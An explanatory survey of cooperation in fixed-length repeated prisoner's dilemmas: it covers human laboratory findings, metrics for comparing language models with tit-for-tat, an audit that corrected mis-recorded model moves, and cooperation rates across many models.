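where H is the number of rounds. To see why, suppose one player lowers the probability slightly below 1. The first departure is then about equally likely to come in any round. It gains T − R once and costs R − P in each round that remains, of which there are (H − 1)/2 on average. In an eight-round game with the usual payoffs, the player gains 2 points and loses 3.5 × 2 = 7. The condition reads 14 ≥ 4, and it holds for any game of three rounds or more. Larger reductions in the probability do no better, because the first departure then tends to come earlier and leaves more rounds of punishment.

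The result depends on the player being unable to treat the last round differently. Defecting only in round eight would still gain 2 points, but while cooperation lasts, the player must be as likely to defect in each of the first seven rounds as in the last. The player can't choose AlwaysDefect either, because doing the opposite of grim trigger after a defection means cooperating. Seven's theorem therefore applies to players who follow one rule throughout, and the backward-induction argument still holds for players who can plan each round separately. Experiments are needed to show whether people follow one rule.

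### Eight-round games in the laboratory

Embrey and colleagues had students at New York University play 20 or 30 games, each with a new, randomly chosen partner. The instructions stated the number of rounds, and the students earned money according to their points. In the eight-round games, 54 students played with "difficult" payoffs and 46 with "easy" ones. Two more groups played four-round games with the same two sets of payoffs.

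Mutual cooperation paid 51 and mutual defection 39 in both versions. In the difficult version, a player who defected on a cooperator got 87 and the cooperator got 5. In the easy version, they got 63 and 22. The easy version is closer to the usual payoffs because the gain from defecting on a cooperator equals the loss from a round of mutual defection instead of mutual cooperation.

To compare the games, the researchers calculated how likely a player must think it is that the other plays grim trigger, rather than AlwaysDefect, for grim trigger to be worth playing. In terms of the payoffs, that probability is

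(P − S) / [(P − S) + (H − 1)(R − P) − (T − R)].

For the usual payoffs and eight rounds, the required belief is 1/13. This is slightly higher than 1/15 because the player doesn't plan to defect in the last round. The table compares it with how often the students cooperated in games 1–15 and in games 16–30.

| Game | Belief required | Cooperation in round one | Cooperation in the last round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
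| Four rounds, difficult | 1.00 | 29%, then 20% | 4%, then 3% |
| Four rounds, easy | 0.41 | 49%, then 45% | 10%, then 4% |
| Eight rounds, difficult | 0.41 | 49%, then 57% | 8%, then 4% |
| Eight rounds, easy | 0.19 | 80%, then 88% | 9%, then 3% |

A longer game seems to encourage cooperation mainly because players can gain more from it, while they still risk only one round of being defected on. Researchers have often assumed instead that people cooperate more in longer games because they can't reason backward through so many rounds. The two middle rows are the most informative here because Embrey and colleagues chose their payoffs so that the easy four-round game and the difficult eight-round game would require the same belief. If the number of reasoning steps mattered in itself, the longer game should have produced more cooperation in round one. The difference was not statistically significant,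 even in the later games, where it had grown to 12 percentage points.

This is evidence against limited reasoning as the main explanation. The last column is also evidence against players following a single rule in every round. In the easy eight-round game, experienced players cooperated 88% of the time in round one and 3% in round eight.

### When the first defection comes

Different experiments seem to show opposite effects of experience. Selten and Stoecker had 35 students at the University of Bielefeld play 25 ten-round games and told them they would never meet the same opponent twice. They asked the students to write down their reasons and expectations as they played. From these notes and the moves, they worked out the round in which each student intended to defect first. The figures from the other experiments are for the first defection that actually occurred.

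| Experiment | Rounds | Mean round of first defection, earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Andreoni and Miller | 10 | 1.5 (game 1) | 5.5 (game 20) |
| Embrey and colleagues, difficult payoffs | 8 | 2.7 (game 1) | 3.0 (game 30) |
| Embrey and colleagues, easy payoffs | 8 | 3.7 (game 1) | 5.1 (game 30) |
| Selten and Stoecker, intended | 10 | 9.2 (game 13) | 7.4 (game 25) |

Embrey and colleagues resolve the conflict by separating two kinds of learning. Beginners often defect in the first round or switch back and forth, and with practice they learn to keep cooperation going, which moves the average first defection later. Once players have learned this, they start to defect a little earlier. In the easy eight-round game, among pairs that got past round one, the round in which cooperation most often broke down came about one round earlier for every ten games played. Selten and Stoecker's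 figures begin at game 13, when most of their students had already learned to cooperate, so they show only the second kind.

According to Embrey and colleagues, players learn to use threshold strategies. A player with threshold m cooperates until round m and defects from then on. If either player defects earlier, the player defects for the rest of the game, as in grim trigger. In eight-round games with easy payoffs, the share of play that fits some threshold strategy rose from 57% in the first game to 89% in the last. With difficult payoffs, it rose only from 50% to 65%.

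A player does best by defecting one round before the opponent plans to, which gives players a reason to defect earlier. Selten and Stoecker described how players adjust with a simple learning rule. A player whose opponent defected first, or in the same round, may defect one round earlier in the next game. A player who defected first may wait one round longer, because the opponent might have gone on cooperating. Only 21 of the 585 adjustments they examined went in a direction the rule excludes. By the last game, the round in which students intended to start defecting averaged 5.5 in one group and 9.0 in another.

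In an experiment by Kagel and McGee (2016), teams of two discussed their moves. They tried to guess when their opponents would defect and to defect one round before that, but they didn't consider that their opponents might be thinking the same way. This may be one reason why cooperation unravels step by step instead of collapsing as soon as players notice the advantage of defecting in the last round.

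Neither experiment was long enough to show whether cooperation eventually disappears. Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, recruited people online to play ten-round games every weekday for four weeks. The 94 who completed the experiment played up to 400 games each, with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 1. For about the first week, the first defection came in an earlier round each day. After the seventh day, the researchers found no further significant change. Players as a group still cooperated in at least 84% of moves.

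Mao and colleagues attribute this cooperation to a minority who refused to defect first. In at least 80% of their games during the stable period, 36 of the 94 players cooperated for as long as their partner did. They earned less than the others, and most of them said in an exit survey that they had followed this policy deliberately. The other 58 cooperated at first, then began defecting in earlier and earlier rounds as they played more games, settling on average at about round eight of ten.

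In simulations by the same researchers, about 10% of players had to be such steadfast cooperators to stop the unraveling before it reached round one. With 40%, the most common threshold among the other players was round nine. Embrey and colleagues are less sure that cooperative types matter so much. Removing the most cooperative players from their own simulations had a limited effect, whereas changing the payoffs made a large difference. Some cooperation survived 1,000 simulated eight-round games with the easy payoffs, but when the same simulated players faced the difficult payoffs, cooperation fell below 10% in under 50 games.

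The experiment by Mao and colleagues favored cooperation in other ways. The payoffs were mild, and players could guess that they would meet the same people again, although they couldn't recognize them. The experiment shows that cooperation can last when players know the number of rounds, but not that it usually will.

### Do people play tit-for-tat?

Someone who calls tit-for-tat the "behavioral equilibrium" of the finite game presumably means that people settle on it in practice, whatever the theory implies. The last round is the clearest test of whether they do, because a tit-for-tat player cooperates there if the other player cooperated in the round before, while a threshold player defects.

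The rise in threshold play can't settle the matter alone, because tit-for-tat and threshold players can make identical moves. If a partner defects in round six and never cooperates again, both may defect to the end. But two tit-for-tat players will cooperate with each other in every round, including the last. If a share q of players used tit-for-tat, random pairing would match two of them in a share q² of games, so last-round cooperation would be at least q². In the later easy eight-round games it was 3%, so at most about 17% of players could have used tit-for-tat. For the difficult payoffs, the limit is 20%.

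Embrey and colleagues' estimates of individual players' strategies are consistent with this. In the eight-round game with easy payoffs, tit-for-tat was the most popular strategy early in the experiment, but late-threshold strategies had replaced it by the end. With difficult payoffs, tit-for-tat and a variant that opens with defection were both common in the first game, but AlwaysDefect was the most common strategy by the last.

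The 36 steadfast cooperators in the experiment by Mao and colleagues are the best evidence for something like tit-for-tat, but the researchers classified them as playing grim trigger and didn't test for tit-for-tat. The two strategies differ only if a partner defects and then returns to cooperation. Threshold players rarely do this, so it is hard to tell whether the steadfast cooperators would have forgiven such a partner.

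Experienced people mostly cooperate up to some round and then defect. The round depends on the payoffs and on how much practice they have had. In the later easy eight-round games, cooperation began to fall after round four or five. Tit-for-tat describes the cooperative part of these games well but not the ending, and it is more forgiving than the threshold strategies that people learn. An agent that is told the game has eight rounds, cooperates for seven and defects in the eighth departs from tit-for-tat, but its play would be ordinary among people.

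The comparison applies only if the players know how many rounds they will play. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, first judged play in a 15-round game by the backward-induction standard. They withdrew that comparison because their prompts had never disclosed the number of rounds, and they now report the cooperation as a behavioral finding. Models that know the length still vary more in how often they cooperate in the last round than the human averages above. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, found that some models cooperate in the last round more than half the time and others never do.

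## How to measure cooperation and exploitation against tit-for-tat

A model's cooperation rate means little unless we know which opponent it played. Tit-for-tat cooperates in all eight rounds with a cooperative partner, but in only one with AlwaysDefect. To say which strategy a model resembles, researchers first need to know how the fixed strategies score and behave against each opponent.

### Scores over eight rounds

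The table shows the total payoffs for five strategies over eight rounds. The first total in each cell is for the row's strategy. The last-round defector plays tit-for-tat for seven rounds and defects in the eighth.

| | Tit-for-tat | AlwaysDefect | AlwaysCooperate | Grim trigger | Last-round defector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 24, 24 | 7, 12 | 24, 24 | 24, 24 | 21, 26 |
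| **AlwaysDefect** | 12, 7 | 8, 8 | 40, 0 | 12, 7 | 12, 7 |
| **AlwaysCooperate** | 24, 24 | 0, 40 | 24, 24 | 24, 24 | 21, 26 |
| **Grim trigger** | 24, 24 | 7, 12 | 24, 24 | 24, 24 | 21, 26 |
| **Last-round defector** | 26, 21 | 7, 12 | 26, 21 | 26, 21 | 22, 22 |

Against AlwaysDefect, the last-round defector does no better than tit-for-tat, because both are already defecting by round eight.

In the top row, tit-for-tat always finishes level or 5 points behind. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, prove that an opponent can't do better than this even if it knows in advance that it is facing tit-for-tat. Applied to the usual payoffs, their argument is short. Give defection a value of 5 and cooperation a value of 0. The opponent's lead in any round is then the value of its own move minus the value of tit-for-tat's move. Since tit-for-tat's move is always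 the opponent's previous one, nearly everything cancels when the rounds are added up:

opponent's final lead = value of opponent's last move − value of tit-for-tat's first move

Tit-for-tat opens with cooperation, so the opponent finishes 5 points ahead if it defects in round eight and level if it cooperates. The opponent's first seven moves change both totals but not the gap between them.

The 5 points are T − S, the largest gap possible in a single round. That averages 0.625 points a round over eight rounds and 0.33 over fifteen. In an endless game the average gap disappears, and *Unbeatable Tit-for-Tat as a Zero-Determinant Strategy* (2021) shows that tit-for-tat then equalizes the two players' expected payoffs whatever the opponent does. The limit on the gap depends on the game as well as the strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who knows that the opponent copies their last move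 can win every round after the first.

A model can keep the gap at 0.625 or less without playing tit-for-tat. The theorem of Duersch and colleagues covers a wider family of strategies, including grim trigger and AlwaysDefect. Grim trigger loses to AlwaysDefect by 5 points, just as tit-for-tat does, and AlwaysDefect never scores less than its opponent.

### What each measure shows

Researchers use several measures because each leaves something out.

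| Measure | How to calculate it | Tit-for-tat's value | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall cooperation rate | Cooperative moves as a share of all moves | 100% with a cooperator, 12.5% with AlwaysDefect | Whether the agent responds to the other player |
| First move | Share of matches the agent opens with cooperation | 100% | Everything after round one |
| Cooperation after cooperation | Share of cooperative moves just after the other player cooperated | 100% | Whether the agent would retaliate |
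| Cooperation after defection | Share of cooperative moves just after the other player defected | 0% | Whether the agent would later forgive |
| Last-round cooperation | Share of cooperative moves in round eight, if the other player cooperated in round seven | 100% | Why the agent defects, if it does |
| Exploit score | Average lead per round of adversarial opponents over the agent | 0.625 against AlwaysDefect | Whether the agent ever cooperates |
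| Gain from AlwaysCooperate | The agent's average payoff per round against AlwaysCooperate, minus 3 | 0 | Whether the agent knew it could defect safely |
| Normalized relative advantage | The agent's lead divided by both players' combined points | Never above 0 | How many points the agent earned |

The rates of cooperation after an opponent cooperates and after an opponent defects come closest to measuring reciprocity, but measuring both requires opponents who sometimes defect. If both players cooperate throughout, the rate of cooperation after defection is undefined, and a researcher has to leave it blank. Entering zero would make AlwaysCooperate look like a player who always retaliates.

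Last-round cooperation needs the condition in the table because tit-for-tat also defects in round eight if the other player defected in round seven. Each match gives at most one observation. With 20 matches per opponent, as Arumugam and colleagues use, the estimate of a true 50% rate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The overall cooperation rate can't replace this measure, because a player who defects only in round eight still cooperates 87.5% of the time.

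In the same study, Arumugam and colleagues describe the exploit score as the additional payoff that adversarial opponents earn over the agent, calculated for each opponent and then averaged. For the prisoner's dilemma they use two adversaries, AlwaysDefect and AltD, which presumably alternates between defecting and cooperating. If so, tit-for-tat's score depends on AltD's first move. If AltD opens with defection, it ends on cooperation and finishes level with tit-for-tat, so the average over both adversaries is 0.3125. If AltD opens with cooperation, it ends on defection and the average is 0.625. AlwaysCooperate would score 3.75 either way, because it falls behind AlwaysDefect by 5 points a round and AltD by an average of 2.5. A score of 5 requires an agent that always cooperates and adversaries that all defect in every round.

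Their paper also gives a formula that doesn't match this description. It subtracts a fixed "fair" payoff of 3, rather than the agent's own payoff, from the adversary's payoff. With this formula, tit-for-tat would score −1.5 against AlwaysDefect, and no agent could score above 2. Some of their reported scores are above 2, so they must have used the verbal description.

Scores are better reported separately for each opponent, because an average over adversaries can hide a serious weakness. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, loses to AlwaysDefect by 10 points. It never retaliates against an opponent that alternates between cooperating and defecting, and loses to it by 20.

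The gain from AlwaysCooperate measures how much the agent exploits its partner. Each defection against AlwaysCooperate adds 2 points, so the gain is 0.25 points a round for the last-round defector and 2 for AlwaysDefect. A gain of zero may mean that the agent won't take advantage of a partner who never retaliates, or that it never discovered the partner wouldn't retaliate, because AlwaysCooperate and tit-for-tat make identical moves until someone defects. An experimenter could check which by showing the model a history in which it has already defected and the partner went on cooperating.

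### Why relative scores favor defection

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GTBench*, introduced normalized relative advantage, or NRA, to compare language models across ten games. In games like the prisoner's dilemma, where one player's gain need not be the other's loss, the formula uses the points each player earned over all matches:

NRA = (agent's points − opponent's points) / (agent's points + opponent's points)

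NRA runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that the agent finished ahead. Duan and colleagues use a search program as the standard opponent for most of their games, but they use tit-for-tat for the prisoner's dilemma. Against tit-for-tat, NRA is a poor guide to good play. Over eight rounds, cooperating throughout gives an NRA of 0, defecting only in the last round gives 5/47 = 0.11, and AlwaysDefect gives 5/19 = 0.26, even though it earns half the cooperator's points. No strategy can do better than 0.26, because AlwaysDefect gets the maximum lead of 5 points with the lowest possible combined total.

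Arumugam and colleagues calculate NRA for each opponent and average the results. If each of the five strategies in the score table plays all five, including a copy of itself, NRA and total points give very different rankings.

| Strategy | Total points | Average NRA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last-round defector | 107 | 0.01 |
| Tit-for-tat | 100 | −0.07 |
| Grim trigger | 100 | −0.07 |
| AlwaysCooperate | 93 | −0.22 |
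| AlwaysDefect | 84 | 0.36 |

AlwaysDefect comes last on points and first on NRA.

Regret, another measure in *GTBench*, has a similar bias. It estimates how much better a player could have done with a different choice, given what the player knows after the game. CodeLlama, a small model trained on code, had lower regret in the prisoner's dilemma than GPT-4. Duan and colleagues looked at the moves and found that this was because GPT-4 cooperated more often. If regret treats the other player's moves as fixed, every cooperative move counts as a mistake, even one that keeps cooperation going.

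### Opponents that tell strategies apart

The score table also shows that tit-for-tat, AlwaysCooperate and grim trigger each earn 24 points against tit-for-tat. Their moves are identical too, since all three cooperate in all eight rounds. Running more matches doesn't help tell them apart, because they differ only in how they respond to a defection and neither player defects in these matches.

A match with tit-for-tat can hide large differences between models. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 defected in every round after another agent had defected just once. Tit-for-tat never defects first, so a model that behaves this way but also never defects first would look the same as one that forgives every defection.

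Two simple opponents are enough to distinguish the main strategies. One is AlwaysDefect, and the other defects only in round three, whatever the agent does. The table lists the moves each strategy would make.

| Strategy | Moves against AlwaysDefect | Moves against a single defection in round three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlwaysCooperate | CCCCCCCC | CCCCCCCC |
| Tit-for-two-tats | CCDDDDDD | CCCCCCCC |
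| Tit-for-tat | CDDDDDDD | CCCDCCCC |
| Last-round defector | CDDDDDDD | CCCDCCCD |
| Grim trigger | CDDDDDDD | CCCDDDDD |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | CDCDCDCD | CCCDDDDD |
| Forgiver | CDCDCDCD | CCCDCCCC |
| AlwaysDefect | DDDDDDDD | DDDDDDDD |

Neither column alone is enough to tell all the strategies apart, but no two strategies have the same pair of entries. For example, win-stay, lose-shift behaves like grim trigger against the single defection: it retaliates, earns 5 points and therefore keeps defecting. The two differ against AlwaysDefect, where win-stay, lose-shift returns to cooperation every second round while grim trigger keeps defecting.

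The single defection should come early. If it came in round seven, a defection by the agent in round eight could be either retaliation or an attempt to profit from the end of the game. Generous tit-for-tat is partly random, so identifying it takes repeated matches.

Two more opponents are worth adding:

- AlwaysCooperate, to measure how much the agent takes from a partner who never retaliates.
- Tit-for-tat, to measure how many points the agent earns from a partner who does. A model that defects against AlwaysCooperate but not against tit-for-tat has learned to exploit selectively.

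Researchers can test whether a last-round defection depends on knowing the game's length by running the same opponents with and without an announced end. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) uses both a known number of rounds and an arbitrary one.

Fixed opponents also follow the same rule against every model, so differences in the results can't come from the opponent adapting. Affonso gives this as a reason for using them. When two language models play each other, either one may be the cause of a low cooperation rate.

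A quicker method is to give the model invented histories and ask for its next move, as Pal and colleagues did with the five situations that define a simple strategy. This can test situations that may never come up in play. However, if the model sees only the previous round, the test can't show how it would behave near the end of an eight-round match, or whether it would keep retaliating for an older defection.

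### Estimating strategies from noisy play

Real players rarely match a strategy perfectly. Strategy-frequency estimation, which Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette introduced in 2011, allows for mistakes. The researcher first chooses a list of candidate strategies. For each one, a program goes through a match and counts the rounds in which the player made the move that the strategy prescribes, given the history so far. If a player follows the strategy in each round with probability β, and m of the eight moves fit, the probability of that sequence of moves is

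β^m × (1 − β)^(8 − m).

Suppose β is 0.9 and an agent plays CCCDCCCC against the single defection. All eight moves fit tit-for-tat, so the sequence has a probability of 0.43 under that strategy. Under AlwaysCooperate, which is wrong in round four, the probability is 0.048. Under grim trigger, which is wrong in the last four rounds, it is below 0.0001. But if the researcher defines grim trigger by the previous round only, it prescribes cooperation again once both players have cooperated. It is then wrong only in round five and fits as well as AlwaysCooperate.

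The program does this for all players and finds the value of β and the candidate strategies' shares that make all the data most probable. The shares describe how common each strategy is in a population of people, or how often one language model uses each strategy across repeated matches.

The method can't distinguish between strategies that predict the same moves in the observed matches. If an agent cooperates with tit-for-tat in all eight rounds, its moves have probability 0.43 under each of three strategies: tit-for-tat, grim trigger and AlwaysCooperate. Any division of the shares among these three therefore fits the data equally well.

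Tests of the method have mostly gone well:

- *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game* (2023) applied it to simulated groups of 32 players whose strategies were known. With β at 0.9, the average estimates for two versions of the game were within one percentage point of the true shares. With noisier play, the method had trouble in one of three versions.
- Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, tested it on Q-learning programs, a simple type of reinforcement learner whose strategy researchers can read directly from a table of learned values. They found the estimates accurate.

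Those programs played 1,000 rounds after training, far more than eight. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a study of people playing against AI, includes only the most common strategies because a long list of candidates can overfit short histories. It reports that 55.6% of people played grim trigger when they could exchange messages only before the game. When they could communicate repeatedly, that share fell by 43.2 percentage points, and the share playing AlwaysCooperate rose to 40.1%. These two strategies can be told apart only in matches where somebody defected, so the estimates may depend on a small part of the data.

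Published scores also differ in meaning. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) applies the method to language models and scores how closely a model's play resembles each strategy, from 0 to 1. A model's scores needn't add up to 1, so they aren't shares of a whole.

### What an audit found in the records

All of these measures assume that the model chose the recorded moves. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that this assumption was often false in their own study, and published a correction based on the raw transcripts. In the study, seven language models played 400 repeated prisoner's dilemmas with the usual payoffs, along with several other games.

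One error was to judge the models by backward induction when the prompts didn't state the length of the game. The first release described games of random length, from 7 to 15 rounds, with a maximum that the players knew, but the program always ran 15 rounds and showed the models only the current round number.

The other error changed the data. The researchers limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces. Some models used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. The program recorded each empty answer as a defection without warning. This happened in 78% of the moves by Kimi K2, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and in 12.6% of all moves in the prisoner's dilemma.

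| Rounds | Empty answers | Cooperation as recorded | Cooperation in real answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | 5% | 90% | 95% |
| 5–6 | 13% | 82% | 94% |
| 9–10 | 15% | 76% | 89% |
| 11–15 | 15% | 76% | 90% |

Empty answers were recorded as defections and became more common as the matches went on, which caused most of the apparent decline in cooperation. The corrected cooperation figures may still be slightly low, because the other models saw the false defections in their histories and may have retaliated. The correction keeps any retaliation because those moves were real answers.

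In the first release, Pechon-Elkins and Chun credited Kimi K2 with "strategic defection timing". They also ranked it highly, because a player who always defects can't lose a match. The models that remained in the corrected ranking had won no matches against Kimi K2, and these false losses had lowered their ratings by 116 to 144 points. In a control auction, the program replaced missing bids with the equilibrium bid, so a model that gave no answer appeared to bid perfectly. Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew their conclusions about Kimi K2 and now count a move only if it matches what they can recover from the model's raw answer.

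In a repeated game, dropping a missing move afterward only partly solves the problem, because the opponent has already responded to whatever was played in its place. Asking the model again with a higher limit or discarding the match would be safer. Arumugam and colleagues avoid a fixed default by making the model choose between the legal moves. But the number of forced choices still matters, especially if they cluster in particular rounds or against particular opponents.

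### Labels, familiar games and wording

A model's answers can also depend on how the prompt describes the game. Arumugam and colleagues call the two moves COOPERATE and DEFECT, while *GTBench* calls them Testify and Silent. "Cooperate" sounds like the right thing to do, and "testify" points to the prisoner story that gave the game its name. Neutral labels, such as the L and R that Pal and colleagues use, make a model less likely to recognize the game, but it may still recognize the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Researchers can change the payoffs while keeping their ranking, and swap which move the prompt lists first.

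Relabeling the actions is a particularly useful test for a model trained on the game. If the model reciprocates when the actions are called COOPERATE and DEFECT but not when they are called L and R, it has learned something about those words rather than a strategy for the game.

The layout of the payoffs may also matter. Affonso describes them in sentences because Akata and colleagues had found that this caused fewer format-related errors than a table. Pechon-Elkins and Chun cite research on other tasks in which changing only spacing, capital letters and separators shifted one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

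Their own test of wording used a bluffing game, not the prisoner's dilemma. They described the same incentives in three ways and measured how often two models bluffed when they held a low value. Claude Haiku bluffed about 59% of the time with every version. GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time with the original wording, 67% with a formal description and 65% with a minimal one. The versions weren't perfectly equivalent, since only the original used the word "bluff" and the other two showed the range of legal claims more prominently.

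The first release had reported the opposite, that rewording eliminated bluffing in both models. The program hadn't saved the round histories for the new versions, so it recorded zero bluffs.

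## How language models play fixed-length games without special training

Models not trained on the prisoner's dilemma play it in very different ways. Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs in which the models were told there would be ten rounds. Some models defected almost every time. Others often cooperated through round nine but never in round ten, and a few usually cooperated even in the last round.

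### Ten announced rounds

The prompts list all earlier moves and give the current round and the total number of rounds. The moves are labeled with neutral letters, such as J and F, which change from match to match. Affonso took this layout from Akata and colleagues, whose study was one of several early ones that covered only a few models. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) summarizes another, in which Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100 rounds against opponents that defected at random. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 tended not to defect first.

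In Affonso's results, cooperation ranges from 1.5% of moves for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates are averages over ten games and all opponents, although they appear in one figure as rates for the prisoner's dilemma. Only four of the ten games are prisoner's dilemmas, and only one of those has the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Another raises the temptation payoff to 7, so two players would earn more by taking turns defecting than by always cooperating.

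In the prisoner's dilemma, the models faced 13 fixed strategies, including AlwaysDefect, a random player and one that does the opposite of its opponent's last move. Tit-for-tat would cooperate in about 79% of its moves against them, assuming that the strategies with no stated opening move start by cooperating. So even a 71.5% cooperation rate doesn't suggest that a model cooperates regardless of what the other player does.

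The models also faced different opponents. Nine of the larger ones played only fixed strategies, once each per game. The other sixteen also played one another, so they often played against models that nearly always defect. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the sixteen, cooperated 39.8% of the time, 30 points less than the larger Claude models. Affonso takes this gap as a sign that Anthropic's training makes more capable models more cooperative.

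Part of that gap arises because Haiku's opponents cooperated less. They had cooperated in the previous round half the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.6's opponents. If Haiku had responded to each move the same way but faced opponents as cooperative as Opus's, it would have cooperated 51% of the time after round one instead of 37%, closing a little under half of the gap. This estimate is rough because a model's own play also affects how often its opponents cooperate.

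Affonso finds that a model's developer predicts its cooperation rate better than its size or generation does. This is clearest for Anthropic, whose four larger models all cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time. OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%. Newer models weren't consistently more or less cooperative. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Google's Flash models became much more cooperative between versions 2.0 and 3, but Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro.

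### The last of ten rounds

The table shows how often nine of the models cooperated in particular rounds, again averaged over the ten games.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 71% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 69% | 65% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 69% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 67% | 61% | 32% |
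| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 66% | 47% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 67% | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 45% | 30% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 19% | 6% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Affonso describes three patterns. Claude Opus 4.6 and two other Claude models still cooperated in the last round of most matches. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54% of matches in each of the first nine rounds, then in none in the tenth. GPT-5 Nano defected throughout. GPT-4.1 showed nearly the same final-round drop as Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell between the first two patterns, and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, showed no drop.

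The 57% for Opus 4.6 includes matches in which the opponent had just defected. If its opponents cooperated as often in round nine as they did on average, about 52 of the 72 had just cooperated, and Opus 4.6 cooperated with roughly 40 of them, or about three-quarters. Experienced people in the eight-round games with easy payoffs cooperated in only 3% of last rounds.

Affonso writes that the Gemini 3 models have internalized the logic of finitely repeated games more completely than their cooperation rates suggest. But defecting only in round ten requires only the first step of backward induction. Stopping there is sensible against tit-for-tat, because the best reply to it is to defect only in the last round.

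GPT-5 Nano defects in every round, which is consistent with backward induction. But a model that treated each round as a separate game would also defect every time, because defection is the dominant strategy in a single round. The two explanations predict different moves only if the game has no known last round.

### Responses to cooperation and defection

Affonso also reports how often each model cooperated after its opponent had cooperated or defected in the previous round.

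| Player | After cooperation | After defection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tit-for-tat, for comparison | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.3 | 34.0% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

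Most models cooperated far more often after their opponent cooperated than after it defected. Opus 4.6 came closest to tit-for-tat. Gemini 3 Pro looks less reciprocal partly because it always defected in round ten. In rounds two to nine, it cooperated about 87% of the time after its opponent cooperated, assuming its opponents cooperated equally often in every round.

Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" and compares them to grim trigger because they almost never cooperated right after an opponent defected. But tit-for-tat never does either. The two strategies differ when an opponent returns to cooperation, after which tit-for-tat cooperates again and grim trigger keeps defecting. The reported percentages don't separate those cases from uninterrupted cooperation. GPT-4.1 also meets the stated criteria for a grudge-holder, although the study's table lists it as a reciprocator.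 The Claude models cooperated 4% to 9% of the time after a defection, which resembles generous tit-for-tat more than the strict version.

Llama 3.3 70B seems to reward defection. Affonso points out that an opponent that learned this could exploit it. The pattern could also arise from averaging over different games, if Llama happened to cooperate more in the games where its opponents defected more.

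Affonso describes play against each fixed strategy only for the standard prisoner's dilemma. The larger Claude models cooperated in every round with AlwaysCooperate and much less with AlwaysDefect. Reciprocating models cooperated at high rates with tit-for-tat, while models such as GPT-5 Nano defected against every opponent. A model that never defects against AlwaysCooperate can't distinguish it from tit-for-tat, so it should cooperate in every round with both, apart from random variation. However, each of the larger models played each of these matches only once.

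### When chance decides the end

If a model defects because it knows which round is last, it should cooperate more when it doesn't know. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, tested this by giving six models the instructions from an earlier experiment with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Some matches had an announced length of one, two or four rounds. In others, the chance of another round after each round was 0, 1/2 or 3/4, which gives the same average lengths. The table shows the percentage of cooperative moves.

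| | 1 round | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | Chance 0 | Chance 1/2 | Chance 3/4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 10 | 10 | 21 | 9 | 27 | 38 |
| Average of the six models | 16 | 21 | 24 | 33 | 38 | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 | 38 | 25 | 31 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 | 25 | 38 | 41 | 63 | 65 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 38 | 47 | 31 | 48 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13 | 25 | 21 | 3 | 23 | 14 |
| o1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
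| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

A match with no chance of a second round is the same game as a match announced as one round long. People cooperated about equally often in both. Claude 3.5 cooperated 38% of the time in one and always in the other, so it must have been responding to the description. Zheng and colleagues conclude that language models in general react too strongly to wording about the future, but the two Claude models account for almost all of the difference in the models' average cooperation rate.

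The models also responded less than people did to the chance of another round. With this experiment's payoffs (100, 65, 35 and 10), steady mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium only if that chance is at least 0.54. People cooperated more when it was 3/4 than when it was 1/2, while the models' average cooperation stayed the same. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, likewise found that cooperation in repeated games hardly changed with the chance of another round.

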